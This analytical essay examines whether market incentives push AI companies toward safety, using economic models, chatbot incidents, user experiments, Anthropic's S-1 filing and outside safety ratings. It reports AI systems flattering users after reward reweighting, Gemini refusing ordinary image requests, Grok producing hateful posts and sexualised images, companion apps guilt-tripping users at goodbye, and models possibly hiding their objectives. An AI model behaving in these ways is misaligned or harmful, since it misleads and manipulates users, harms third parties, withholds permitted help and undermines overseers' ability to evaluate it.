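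This makes it easier to enter the market, but Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that it can also start a race to the bottom on safety. They assume rather than show that newcomers face looser standards, but the assumption is plausible. Some regulations apply only to models trained with large amounts of computing power, and a small company's failures may go unnoticed because fewer people use its product. If so, reputation protects users of well-known chatbots better than users of obscure ones, who may need the protection just as much.

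### Releasing too early

A company also has to decide when a product is safe enough to release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models a company that can release an AI system that may be unsafe, or test it first. If the system is safe, the company makes a profit and its customers benefit. If it is unsafe, it harms society, and the company pays for only part of the harm.

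For a single company, private and social interests agree when

unpaid harm ÷ harm the company pays for = consumers' benefit ÷ company's profit

Suppose a safe system would bring the company 100 and consumers 200, while an unsafe one would do 3,000 worth of harm, of which the company pays 300. Leaving aside what the company could learn from testing, it will want to release the system once the chance that it is safe exceeds 75%. Society should wait until that chance exceeds 91%. Raising the company's share of the harm to 1,000 would make it wait for 91% too. The company doesn't have to pay for all of the harm, because it doesn't receive all of the benefit. If it had to pay the full 3,000, it would wait for 97%.

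Competition can upset this balance even when liability is set at the right level. If the first of two companies to release a system gains a lasting advantage, both may release too early. If their systems share the same weaknesses, each company may instead wait for the other to go first, and both may release later than would be best for them together.

*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a UChicago News article, describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn of companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. In the model, as more companies join the race, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed and a smaller share on safety. Companies may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good, because a disaster would hurt them whether or not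 they took part.

This seems to contradict Tsoy's finding that competition can increase spending on safety, but the companies in the two models compete for different things. A travel agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and wins customers, whereas a company racing for a single large prize gains nothing by being safer if it comes second. The chatbot market probably has elements of both, since providers compete to release new systems and also sell to firms that want few accidents.

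### Whether unsafe products sell

These models bear on a wider dispute about how far markets will pay for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Optimists argue that a chatbot that misbehaves is a bad product. A shop won't keep a customer-service assistant that insults customers or invents refund rules, and it can test several assistants before choosing one. Preference training supports this view, because it made chatbots better at following instructions and somewhat less toxic. There is a precedent in computer security, where companies began to spend heavily on preventing breaches once breaches became expensive. Tsoy's formula for accident costs has the same form as one that Gordon and Loeb used in 2002 to study security spending.

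In *Want to win the AGI race?*, Aschenbrenner extends the argument to much more powerful systems. He argues that society cares a great deal about safety, so a company that builds AGI may be able to deploy it only if it can align it. A solution to alignment could then be worth a lot of money. This is the optimists' best argument that the profit motive can address the largest risks, but it depends less on customers than on governments and the public, who have to recognise the danger in time and be able to stop the release.

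Critics agree that companies will fix failures that embarrass them. But they object that buyers reward what they can see, and in ordinary use buyers cannot tell a safe chatbot from one that only appears safe. Buyers will therefore pay for fewer racist answers and fewer bomb recipes, but companies may neglect harms that appear late, are hard to trace or fall on people who never chose the product. A rejected job applicant, for example, is not a customer of the company whose chatbot ranked the applications.

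Törnberg's results fit this prediction well, since the models he tested didn't penalise Black names, which auditors often check, but did penalise African American English. The results don't show why developers corrected one bias and not the other. The developers may not have known about the second, but a company has little financial reason to look for a harm that no customer has noticed.

Tsoy's formula gives an idea of how much traceability matters. If an accident does 1,000 in harm, people trace one such accident in ten to the chatbot, and the firm pays half the damage in those cases, the firm pays an average of 50 per accident, a twentieth of the harm. With a β of 1, it buys 22% of the safety data it would buy if it paid for all the harm, and avoidable accidents are about four and a half times as common as they would be in that case.

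Even if all harm could be traced to the company that caused it, the company would not have enough financial reason to prevent a catastrophe, because it can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $10 billion faces a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the expected loss to the company and its shareholders is at most $100 million. On financial grounds alone, the company would not spend more than $100 million to remove the risk, although society would gain from spending up to $10 billion.

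Optimists can reply that hidden harms can still come to light, because researchers and journalists uncover them, victims sue, and business customers can demand evidence before they buy. Methods that companies develop for profit may also help with other harms. A team that has learned to build cheap, accurate classifiers for one danger can build them for another. A provider might also make trustworthiness its main selling point. CNAS (2026), a report from an American think tank, notes that how a company makes money can increase or reduce its customers' demand for safety. A hospital that pays for a clinical assistant has more reason to ask for evidence of safety than someone who uses a free chatbot for amusement.

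This is a good reply for harms that outsiders can detect, but it means the market depends on their work to succeed. Somebody has to pay the researchers who compare two dialects or read thousands of conversations, and a company that benefits when harms go unnoticed is unlikely to fund them. The methods are also less certain to transfer than the reply suggests. Fine-tuning that stops a model from giving harmful answers in tests may leave the tendency in place, and once the visible problem has gone, customers have less reason to pay for a more thorough fix.

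The optimists' case is strongest when the buyer suffers the harm, notices it quickly and can switch to a competitor. It is weakest for sycophancy, because users may enjoy the behaviour that harms them. If people spend more time with a chatbot that agrees with them, training it to disagree when they are wrong could lose the company money. A company that cared only about profit would then have no reason to pay for that training, however cheap, unless the flattery eventually cost the company more than it brought in.

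## How companies acted when harmful behaviour cost or earned them money

If the economic argument is right, companies should act quickly against harms that their customers notice and dislike, and slowly or not at all against harms that affect outsiders or that users enjoy. The best-known incidents mostly fit this pattern, but they are weak evidence for the argument because law, bad publicity and the wishes of staff usually gave companies reasons to do what was also profitable.

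### Offensive posts and pictures

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 as a chatbot that talked like a teenager. Users found that it would repeat what they told it to say, and it was soon praising Hitler and insulting women and minorities. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and apologised the same week. Tay was a free experiment with no paying customers, so switching it off cost Microsoft almost nothing. The quick shutdown is therefore weak evidence of how much money the company would have given up to stop harmful behaviour.

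Microsoft's next chatbot, Zo, avoided politics and religion. The journalist Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin reported in Quartz in 2018 that when she mentioned being bullied for being Muslim, Zo replied that it had no interest in discussing religion. Avoiding these subjects protected Microsoft from repeating the error that had embarrassed it, and bland refusals rarely make the news, but it also meant that Zo brushed off users who brought them up.

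In February 2024, a safety measure caused Google's Gemini chatbot to mishandle requests for pictures of people. Users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 got pictures of Black and Asian people in uniform, and Gemini refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped Gemini from drawing people within about two days of the pictures spreading. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, said Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended. Google brought back pictures of people six months later, starting with paying users.

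In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and restricted Grok's replies the same day. It later blamed an update that was live for 16 hours. The update's instructions, which cost little to remove, told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

xAI had promoted Grok partly on its lack of restraint, so the failure grew out of a selling point. It also seems to have cost the company little. A Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's content, and Poland's government said it would complain to the European Commission. But xAI launched its next model the following day, and within a week the US Defense Department announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million.

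xAI moved more slowly when the victims were outsiders. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, mostly women and sometimes children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which some 23,000 appeared to show children. On 9 January xAI limited the image tool on X to paying subscribers, which left it open to any abuser willing to pay. X announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for anyone. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation. Reuters reporters could still get some such pictures in February.

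Teaching a model to refuse one kind of edit is harder than deleting a line of instructions, but xAI could have switched off image editing within days, as Google had done with Gemini's generation of images of people. Many of the tool's users wanted the pictures, and the people in the photographs were not the ones using it. Legal pressure therefore explains the eventual change better than lost customers do, though nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

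### Restrictions for minors

Character.AI lets users talk to invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. Character.AI added warnings that pointed users to a suicide hotline, and soon afterwards introduced a more restricted model for teenagers. In November 2025 it ended open-ended chat for users under 18.

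The company's chief executive said that minors made up less than 10% of users. By banning them, the company therefore gave up a small part of its traffic to reduce a legal risk that threatened the whole business. The timing may have had more to do with the law than with the company's reputation. California had passed rules for companion chatbots that October, and two US senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before the company announced its decision.

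OpenAI took a similar step-by-step path. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a watchdog's tests from the summer of 2025. Researchers posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds, and ChatGPT usually warned them against risky behaviour but then gave them detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury. That August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month later and began estimating users' ages in early 2026. When it launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, it was facing a series of lawsuits over the harm or deaths of young people, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026).

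OpenAI automatically moves users to the teen version of ChatGPT if they give an age between 13 and 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It reminds teenagers to take breaks. Parents with linked accounts can set quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations, now including signs of an eating disorder. OpenAI's system cards now also include tests of how its models treat minors.

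Some of these rules probably cost OpenAI usage. A 2025 survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, cited by the Associated Press, found that half of American teenagers regularly used AI companions, and a chatbot that says it has no feelings is less appealing as a companion. But the teen version also offers guided study, quizzes and homework reminders, and parents who trust it may let their children keep using it. OpenAI says it aims to put teenagers' safety first. The announcement doesn't show whether the company acted out of sincere concern, because of lawsuits or to keep future customers, since any of these would have led to much the same announcement.

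### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Harmful behaviour is harder to remove when users like it. OpenAI updates ChatGPT's model every few months, first comparing each new version with the old one on a small share of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one update that went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

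In a hypothetical example, the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on the thumbs signal | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Training favours the honest answer until users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings carry a third of the weight in the reward, and then it favours flattery. Each change to the weighting can look harmless by itself. OpenAI tested several of its changes separately, and each seemed beneficial.

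The finished update did well on most of OpenAI's measures, and users in the trial liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could stop a release. The company gave the positive results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update. The AI newsletter Interconnects sympathises with the difficulty, because it is hard to say what is wrong with a model that seems strange, and relying on such impressions feels risky.

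OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. ChatGPT began to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them into impulsive decisions. Users posted examples and mocked them. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat personality and behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when trial results look good.

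Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in the New York Times in November 2025 that people in the trial who got the new version were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. They also reported that the team responsible for the model's behaviour had warned that the new version was too eager to please. If this is right, OpenAI had evidence that the sycophantic version was good for business, at least over a few weeks, and released it despite its own specialists' objections.

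The rollback shows that the trial poorly predicted what a much larger public would accept. Public ridicule may explain only part of the speed, since OpenAI could restore the old model in a day and some of its staff had disliked the update from the start. The rollback also removed only the update's excesses. Most of the harmful conversations that Moore and colleagues later collected were with GPT-4o, which also did badly in the five-chatbot delusion test.

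Removing GPT-4o altogether proved harder. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they had lost a friend or that the new model was cold. Within about a day, the company agreed to give GPT-4o back to paying customers, and a week later it said it was making GPT-5 warmer. In October, according to the same New York Times report, the head of ChatGPT told staff in a memo that the safer model was not connecting with users and that the company was under the greatest competitive pressure it had ever faced. The memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

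OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The figure understates demand, because most users had no access to the model. OpenAI had kept this riskier model available for six months, mainly because some customers wanted it.

### Companions and adult content

Companies that sell companionship make money from users' attachment to their chatbots. Replika, a companion app, removed erotic role-play in February 2023 under pressure from Italy's data protection authority, which had taken action against the app. Users protested, many of them in distress, and their pressure led the company to restore the feature in March for people who had joined before February.

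Scandals did not always make companies more careful. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) points out that Meta began allowing its chatbots to engage in explicit romantic role-play after families had sued Character.AI over similar relationships. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed romantic conversations with children, and Meta removed that passage after the reporters asked about it. xAI introduced Ani, a flirtatious cartoon companion for paying users, less than a week after the "MechaHitler" posts.

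In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 real farewells to companion apps and found that the most popular apps often answered with guilt, hints of missing out or similar tactics. In experiments, such replies produced up to 14 times as much engagement after the goodbye. They also made people more likely to say that they would quit the app and speak badly of it, which a company that tracks only the length of conversations would not notice.

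OpenAI came close to entering this market. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. The company delayed the launch to early 2026, then delayed it again. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns. According to the Wall Street Journal, the company's age-estimation system had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults.

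Here investors' fear for OpenAI's reputation may have outweighed the money to be made from adult content. But OpenAI was also dropping side projects to concentrate on business customers, and it could not reliably keep children from accessing the content. Any one of these reasons could have been enough on its own.

### Whether users prefer to be flattered

The incidents suggest that people like sycophantic chatbots, but people who protest online or stay up all night with a companion chatbot are not typical users. Experiments can test whether typical users also like sycophantic chatbots by randomly assigning people to a more or less sycophantic one.

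In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or harming someone. They then ran two experiments, with 1,604 people in total, in which participants read or received advice about a personal conflict. In one experiment, participants talked to a chatbot about a real dispute of their own. Those who got sycophantic advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the advice as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

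When a chatbot gives a user flattering advice about a quarrel, the advice harms both the user and the other person. The other person is not a customer, and the user may never notice the harm because the advice looked good.

Rathje and colleagues found a similar preference in politics in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). Participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them to ones that challenged them. Talking to an agreeable chatbot made their views more extreme and more certain, yet they saw it as unbiased and the disagreeable one as biased. They may have preferred it partly because they disliked being contradicted, just as most people would dislike a rude but accurate adviser.

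People do not always prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. In *Flattering to Deceive*, Carro (2024) had 100 people answer factual questions using either ordinary ChatGPT or a version built to agree with them. Those with the agreeable version trusted it less and used it less, probably because they could catch its errors, whereas someone asking for advice about a quarrel has no correct answer to check against. This fits the economic argument, since buyers penalise companies for faults they can see.

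All these experiments were short, and they measured ratings and intentions more than lasting use. OpenAI's trials on its own users come closer to measuring what matters for profit, but the company has not published the data. No public experiment seems to have randomly assigned ordinary customers to a more or a less sycophantic chatbot and followed them long enough to see who kept using it and who paid for it.

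### Share prices, business customers and advertisers

Share prices offer another way to estimate what an incident costs. In an event study, a researcher predicts how a company's shares would have moved on a given day without the event, usually from the movement of the whole market, and subtracts that from what happened:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

α and β describe how the share normally moves with the market. On 26 February 2024, the Monday after Google paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people, shares in its parent company Alphabet fell by about 4.4%, while the main American share index fell by 0.4%. With an α of 0 and a β of 1, the abnormal return is −4.0%. Alphabet was then worth about $1.8 trillion, so this is a loss of roughly $72 billion.

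Google's shares fell two trading days after the pause, when investors were also worried that the company was losing ground in AI generally. The pictures may only have reminded them of that worry, so the fall should not be treated as the cost of the incident. The shares recovered within a month, helped by a report that Apple might use Gemini. A researcher would need to study many incidents to separate such causes, so that the effects of unrelated news average out.

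Studies of data breaches have used share prices to measure what an incident costs a company. Cavusoglu and colleagues (2004) found that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a breach. There appears to be no comparably good study of harmful chatbot output. Serious incidents have been few, and several of the companies involved, including OpenAI, Character.AI and xAI, had no publicly traded shares when they happened. Companies like Microsoft and Google do have publicly traded shares, but their chatbots are a small part of what investors are valuing.

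Business customers have more direct influence, because a few of them can account for a large share of a provider's income, but they don't always use it to ask for more safety. Anthropic wanted to keep records of how customers used its most capable models, partly to catch criminals working through stolen accounts, but many customers wanted it to keep none. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a compromise it worked out with more than 100 customers in industries such as finance, health care and law. The records needed to detect misuse will stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. Until the system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use these models without data retention.

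The demand is reasonable, because hospitals and banks have good reason to protect their records. But it meant Anthropic had to redesign a safeguard and, in the meantime, do without stored data it considered useful. The dispute may also have reduced its sales. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists data retention, unpopular models and a strong competitor from OpenAI among the reasons for what he regards as a weak third quarter. Revenue still grew by 45% in those three months, and nobody has worked out how much each cause contributed.

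Anthropic has also accepted a large cost to keep restrictions on how its models are used. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. A company that considered only its next contract would probably have agreed. But the dispute also brought Anthropic favourable attention, and Claude briefly became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Because Anthropic sells itself as the responsible choice, it is hard to tell whether it acted on its values or to protect its long-term reputation.

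Advertisers have had less time to influence chatbots. They can stop advertising on a platform because of what appears beside their adverts, as IBM and others did with X in 2023. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026 and said that it would keep them out of conversations about health, mental health and politics. That protects advertisers from appearing beside a conversation with a suicidal user, but it doesn't require ChatGPT to handle the conversation any better. Adverts could even make flattery more profitable, since a company that sells them earns more when people stay longer.

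### What Anthropic told investors about harmful output

Before selling shares to the public, an American company must file a document listing what could go wrong with the investment. Anthropic filed one on 26 October 2026. The risk section takes up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It is 69,800 words long, while Meta's was 15,600 (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

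In its S-1, Anthropic describes several ways in which harmful output could cost it money. Its business would suffer if its safeguards failed and criminals used its models to cause damage. Its models might also improve too quickly for it to build adequate protections in time, which could lead to incidents, regulation and a damaged reputation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, also reports the company's warning that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, because they have become better at hiding their objectives. The company also says that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

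Anthropic also warns that a serious incident at any leading AI company could damage the whole industry's reputation. That gives each company a reason to care about its rivals' safety but weakens its reason to pay for its own. Suppose a failure at a company with a quarter of the market would cost the industry $4 billion in sales, with losses in proportion to market share. The company itself would lose $1 billion, so on those grounds alone it would spend no more than $1 billion to prevent the $4 billion loss.

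Anthropic says that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophe caused by AI. This supports the earlier point that a company can lose no more than it owns, however great the damage.

Lawyers have a reason to list every possible risk, because shareholders can sue over dangers a company failed to mention. The length of Anthropic's list is therefore weak evidence of how worried the company is, and weaker evidence of what it will spend. The list does confirm that Anthropic sees harmful output as a threat to its revenue as well as its principles. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety, to look like a normal company. He also notes that Anthropic will not slow the development of its most advanced models unless the rest of the industry does the same.

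Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the public learns little about the risks to itself, and he wants companies to publish a second document about those. The form covers only dangers to investors, so his complaint is more about the law than about Anthropic. But the gap is real, because a chatbot that misleads a million people without their noticing is not a risk to shareholders until somebody finds out.

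### What company researchers study

If companies neglect harms that don't cost them money, they should publish less research on those harms. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five large companies and six American universities. Using a language model, they classified 1,178 of the papers as work on safety or reliability. They then searched titles and abstracts for words related to risks that appear once a product is in use, and divided the credit for each paper according to where its authors worked.

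By this count, 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with such risks. Only six company papers covered what the researchers call behavioural risks, such as persuasion and sycophancy, and none studied addiction or relationships with chatbots. Strauss and colleagues conclude that commercial incentives shape what companies study, but their figures only partly support this.

| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University papers per company paper |
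|---|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 2.3 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Behavioural risks | 16 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 6.6 |

Companies published relatively more than universities on factual and coding errors, which paying customers notice, and much less on misinformation, which mostly harms other people. The economic argument predicts both results. But companies and universities devoted similar shares of their papers to behavioural risks. University researchers had no chatbot revenue to protect and still wrote almost nothing about addiction, and the university papers found in the search didn't cover relationships with chatbots either.

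Profit therefore can't be the whole explanation. Universities lack the conversation records needed to study these harms, and until 2025 few people used chatbots for intimate advice. Strauss and colleagues also blame a belief among safety researchers that catastrophic risks matter most, which draws attention from everyday products. The gap in medicine may exist just because universities have medical schools.

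A keyword search also misses papers that use other words and research that companies don't publish. OpenAI has said it was already studying emotional reliance before April 2025 but had not yet used that work in its release decisions. The collection ends a month before the GPT-4o update, so it can't show whether the scandal changed what companies chose to study.

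## How outsiders have checked companies' safety statements

Most buyers can't test a chatbot with thousands of prompts or read the records of its training, so they depend on what the company or an outside rater says about its safety. A company may conclude from its own tests that a model is safe enough to release, and may report those tests in a system card. An independent body may rate the product or the company, or the company may pay an auditor for a certificate. These assurances differ in what they cover and who is responsible for them.

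| Assurance | Who sets the standard | Who sees the evidence | Who pays | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own finding | The company | Its staff and any testers it invites | The company | The model met the company's own conditions for release |
| System card | Mostly the company | Readers, but only what the company reports | The company | Nothing by itself, because a card has no pass mark |
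| Independent rating | The rating body | The rater, usually from published documents or the chatbot's answers | Donors, universities, members or customers | The product or company did well on the rater's measures |
| Paid certificate | A standards organisation | The auditor, who can inspect internal records | The company seeking the certificate | The company's procedures met the standard |

### From a test result to a release

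Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how a company reaches its own finding. Anthropic's safety policy required stronger protections for any model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. This threshold concerns the speed of AI development, not harmful answers, but the policy handled help with weapons in much the same way.

1. Anthropic gave the model automated research tasks. In one, the model had to make a program run faster, and its best version was 427 times as fast. Anthropic had equated a 300-fold gain with about 40 hours of expert work.
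2. The model did so well on most of these tasks that Anthropic could no longer use them to show that it was below the threshold.
3. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None thought that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.
4. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold, and released it with the level of protection it already used for its strongest models.

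Outsiders could use the released model, run public tests on it and check whether Anthropic's reasoning was consistent. They couldn't repeat the internal tests or question the 16 employees. Even if those employees had been a random sample of staff, the fact that none of them disagreed would be compatible with up to 17% of staff disagreeing. All 16 also worked for a company that wanted to sell the model. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing in the card how thin the evidence was, since outsiders wouldn't otherwise have known.

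Companies can change the safety thresholds they set for themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger levels. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, but most such risk management is still voluntary.

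### System cards that were thin, late or disputed

A system card is useful to a customer only if it covers the harms the customer cares about. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2026) compared the websites and technical documents of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google described some safeguards for individual users, and OpenAI's documents covered sycophancy and emotional dependence. But all four companies wrote little about protecting individual users, and none of their websites named the person responsible for it. Aaronson and Moreno also asked the chatbots about their makers' policies, but they acknowledge that the answers are weaker evidence because a chatbot has no reliable knowledge of how its maker operates.

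The documents give more detail about dangerous abilities, but often too little for anyone to repeat the tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies studied adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model scored higher because it had seen the questions in training.

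Some companies published a model's card only after releasing the model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and had not published a safety report by 9 April. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) called this an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google replied that the release was experimental, and it published a short card later that month. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card about six weeks later. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1, saying that the model was not at the frontier of AI capability.

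OpenAI's explanation may be reasonable for a model that adds no new dangerous ability. But customers were using GPT-4.1 in their own products, and even a chatbot that is not the most capable available can give a teenager bad advice.

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and the watchdog read the framework as requiring protections against a misaligned model at that level. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the framework required them only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which its tests had not shown. A framework gives outsiders little protection if the company can decide what it means after testing a model.

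### How AILuminate turns answers into grades

MLCommons, an industry association, grades chatbots with a test called AILuminate. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The testers send a chatbot prompts about 12 types of harm, including violent crime, self-harm, hate and unqualified medical or voting advice. They keep the prompts for official tests secret. Several language models then judge whether each answer breaks the rules, and people check a small share of the verdicts.

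The score is the percentage of answers that break the rules:

S = unsafe answers ÷ all answers × 100%

For every grade except the highest, the testers divide this score by a reference score. The reference is the worse of the scores from the two best-performing models with open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. The last column shows what the grades would mean if the reference score were 4%.

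| Grade | Rule | Unsafe answers if the reference scores 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% unsafe | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference score | Up to 2% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference score | 2% to 6% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to under 3 times the reference score | 6% to under 12% |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference score | 12% or more |

A "Good" chatbot is therefore about as safe on this test as the best small open models, which may not be very safe. One report published by MLCommons puts the boundaries between grades at 10.9%, 32.6% and 65.1% of answers breaking the rules, which implies a reference score of about 21.7%. On that scale, a chatbot could break the rules in nearly a third of its answers to these deliberately risky prompts and still get a "Good".

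The judging models also make mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues designed them to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, so they flag many safe ones. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe answers 1% of the time and the reference 4% of the time, and the judges catch all of these but also flag 2% of the safe answers. The measured scores are

Chatbot: 1% + 0.02 × 99% = 2.98%

Reference: 4% + 0.02 × 96% = 5.92%

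The true ratio is 0.25, but the measured ratio is 0.503, so the chatbot just misses "Very Good". Ghosh and colleagues argue that comparison with the reference greatly reduces the effect of such errors, because they affect the reference too. The comparison helps, but false flags still push the ratios towards 1. They also make "Excellent" impossible to achieve, because even a flawless chatbot would score 2% with these judges.

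A chatbot's grade can also change when the chatbot hasn't, because the grade depends on how its score compares with a reference. A chatbot that scores 3% is graded "Good" when the reference scores 4%, and "Fair" once better small models bring the reference down to 2%. This puts pressure on companies to keep improving, but it makes a grade hard to interpret without its date. MLCommons requires companies that advertise a grade to give the date they looked it up, and the language and version of the test.

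MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists safety grades for models from 2024, none of them "Excellent". Claude 3.5 Sonnet was "Very Good", GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were "Good", and the small research model OLMo was "Poor". Mistral Large was "Fair" on its own and "Good" with a filter on its output, so a firm that chose it for the "Good" grade would need to turn on the filter to get that level of safety.

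The test uses one prompt at a time and assumes a user with at most moderate skill, so it can't detect a delusion that builds up over weeks or show how well a chatbot resists an expert attacker. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that every model in that test became less safe when testers used jailbreaks, including several leading models with "Good" or "Very Good" grades.

Companies with products to sell also helped to write the test. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* lists OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA as participants, alongside universities and nonprofits. The companies' engineers know how chatbots fail, and the secret prompts make it harder for them to train for the test. But the companies also benefit if the scale makes their products look good. MLCommons (2026) has announced a programme, backed by Google, Microsoft, Qualcomm and the accounting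 firm KPMG, that will sell developers practice tests as well as official ones and turn the results into a simple risk label.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, published in 2023, for organisations that build or use AI. It requires a company to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, monitor its systems and correct problems. Before certifying a company, an auditor reads its documents, interviews staff and checks whether they follow the procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified.

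The standard sets no limit on how often a chatbot may give a dangerous answer. The company decides which risks it will accept, and the auditor checks that it made and recorded the decision properly. If two companies assessed the risk of bad medical advice and one accepted an error rate of 0.1% and the other 5%, both could pass. In promoting its own programme, MLCommons also argues that the standard doesn't specify the measurements needed to show that a model's risk is acceptable.

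A certificate can still be valuable. A hospital that reports a dangerous answer will want someone at the supplier to be responsible for dealing with it, and an auditor can check internal records that a public rater never sees. AILuminate can show that a chatbot gives dangerous answers, but not whether anyone at the company will fix them.

The company chooses and pays the auditor, who may lose a customer by being strict. Accreditation rules limit this conflict, for example by barring certifiers from advising the companies they certify, but the company still pays. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied this conflict in a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the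 researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more honestly, and the factories then polluted less.

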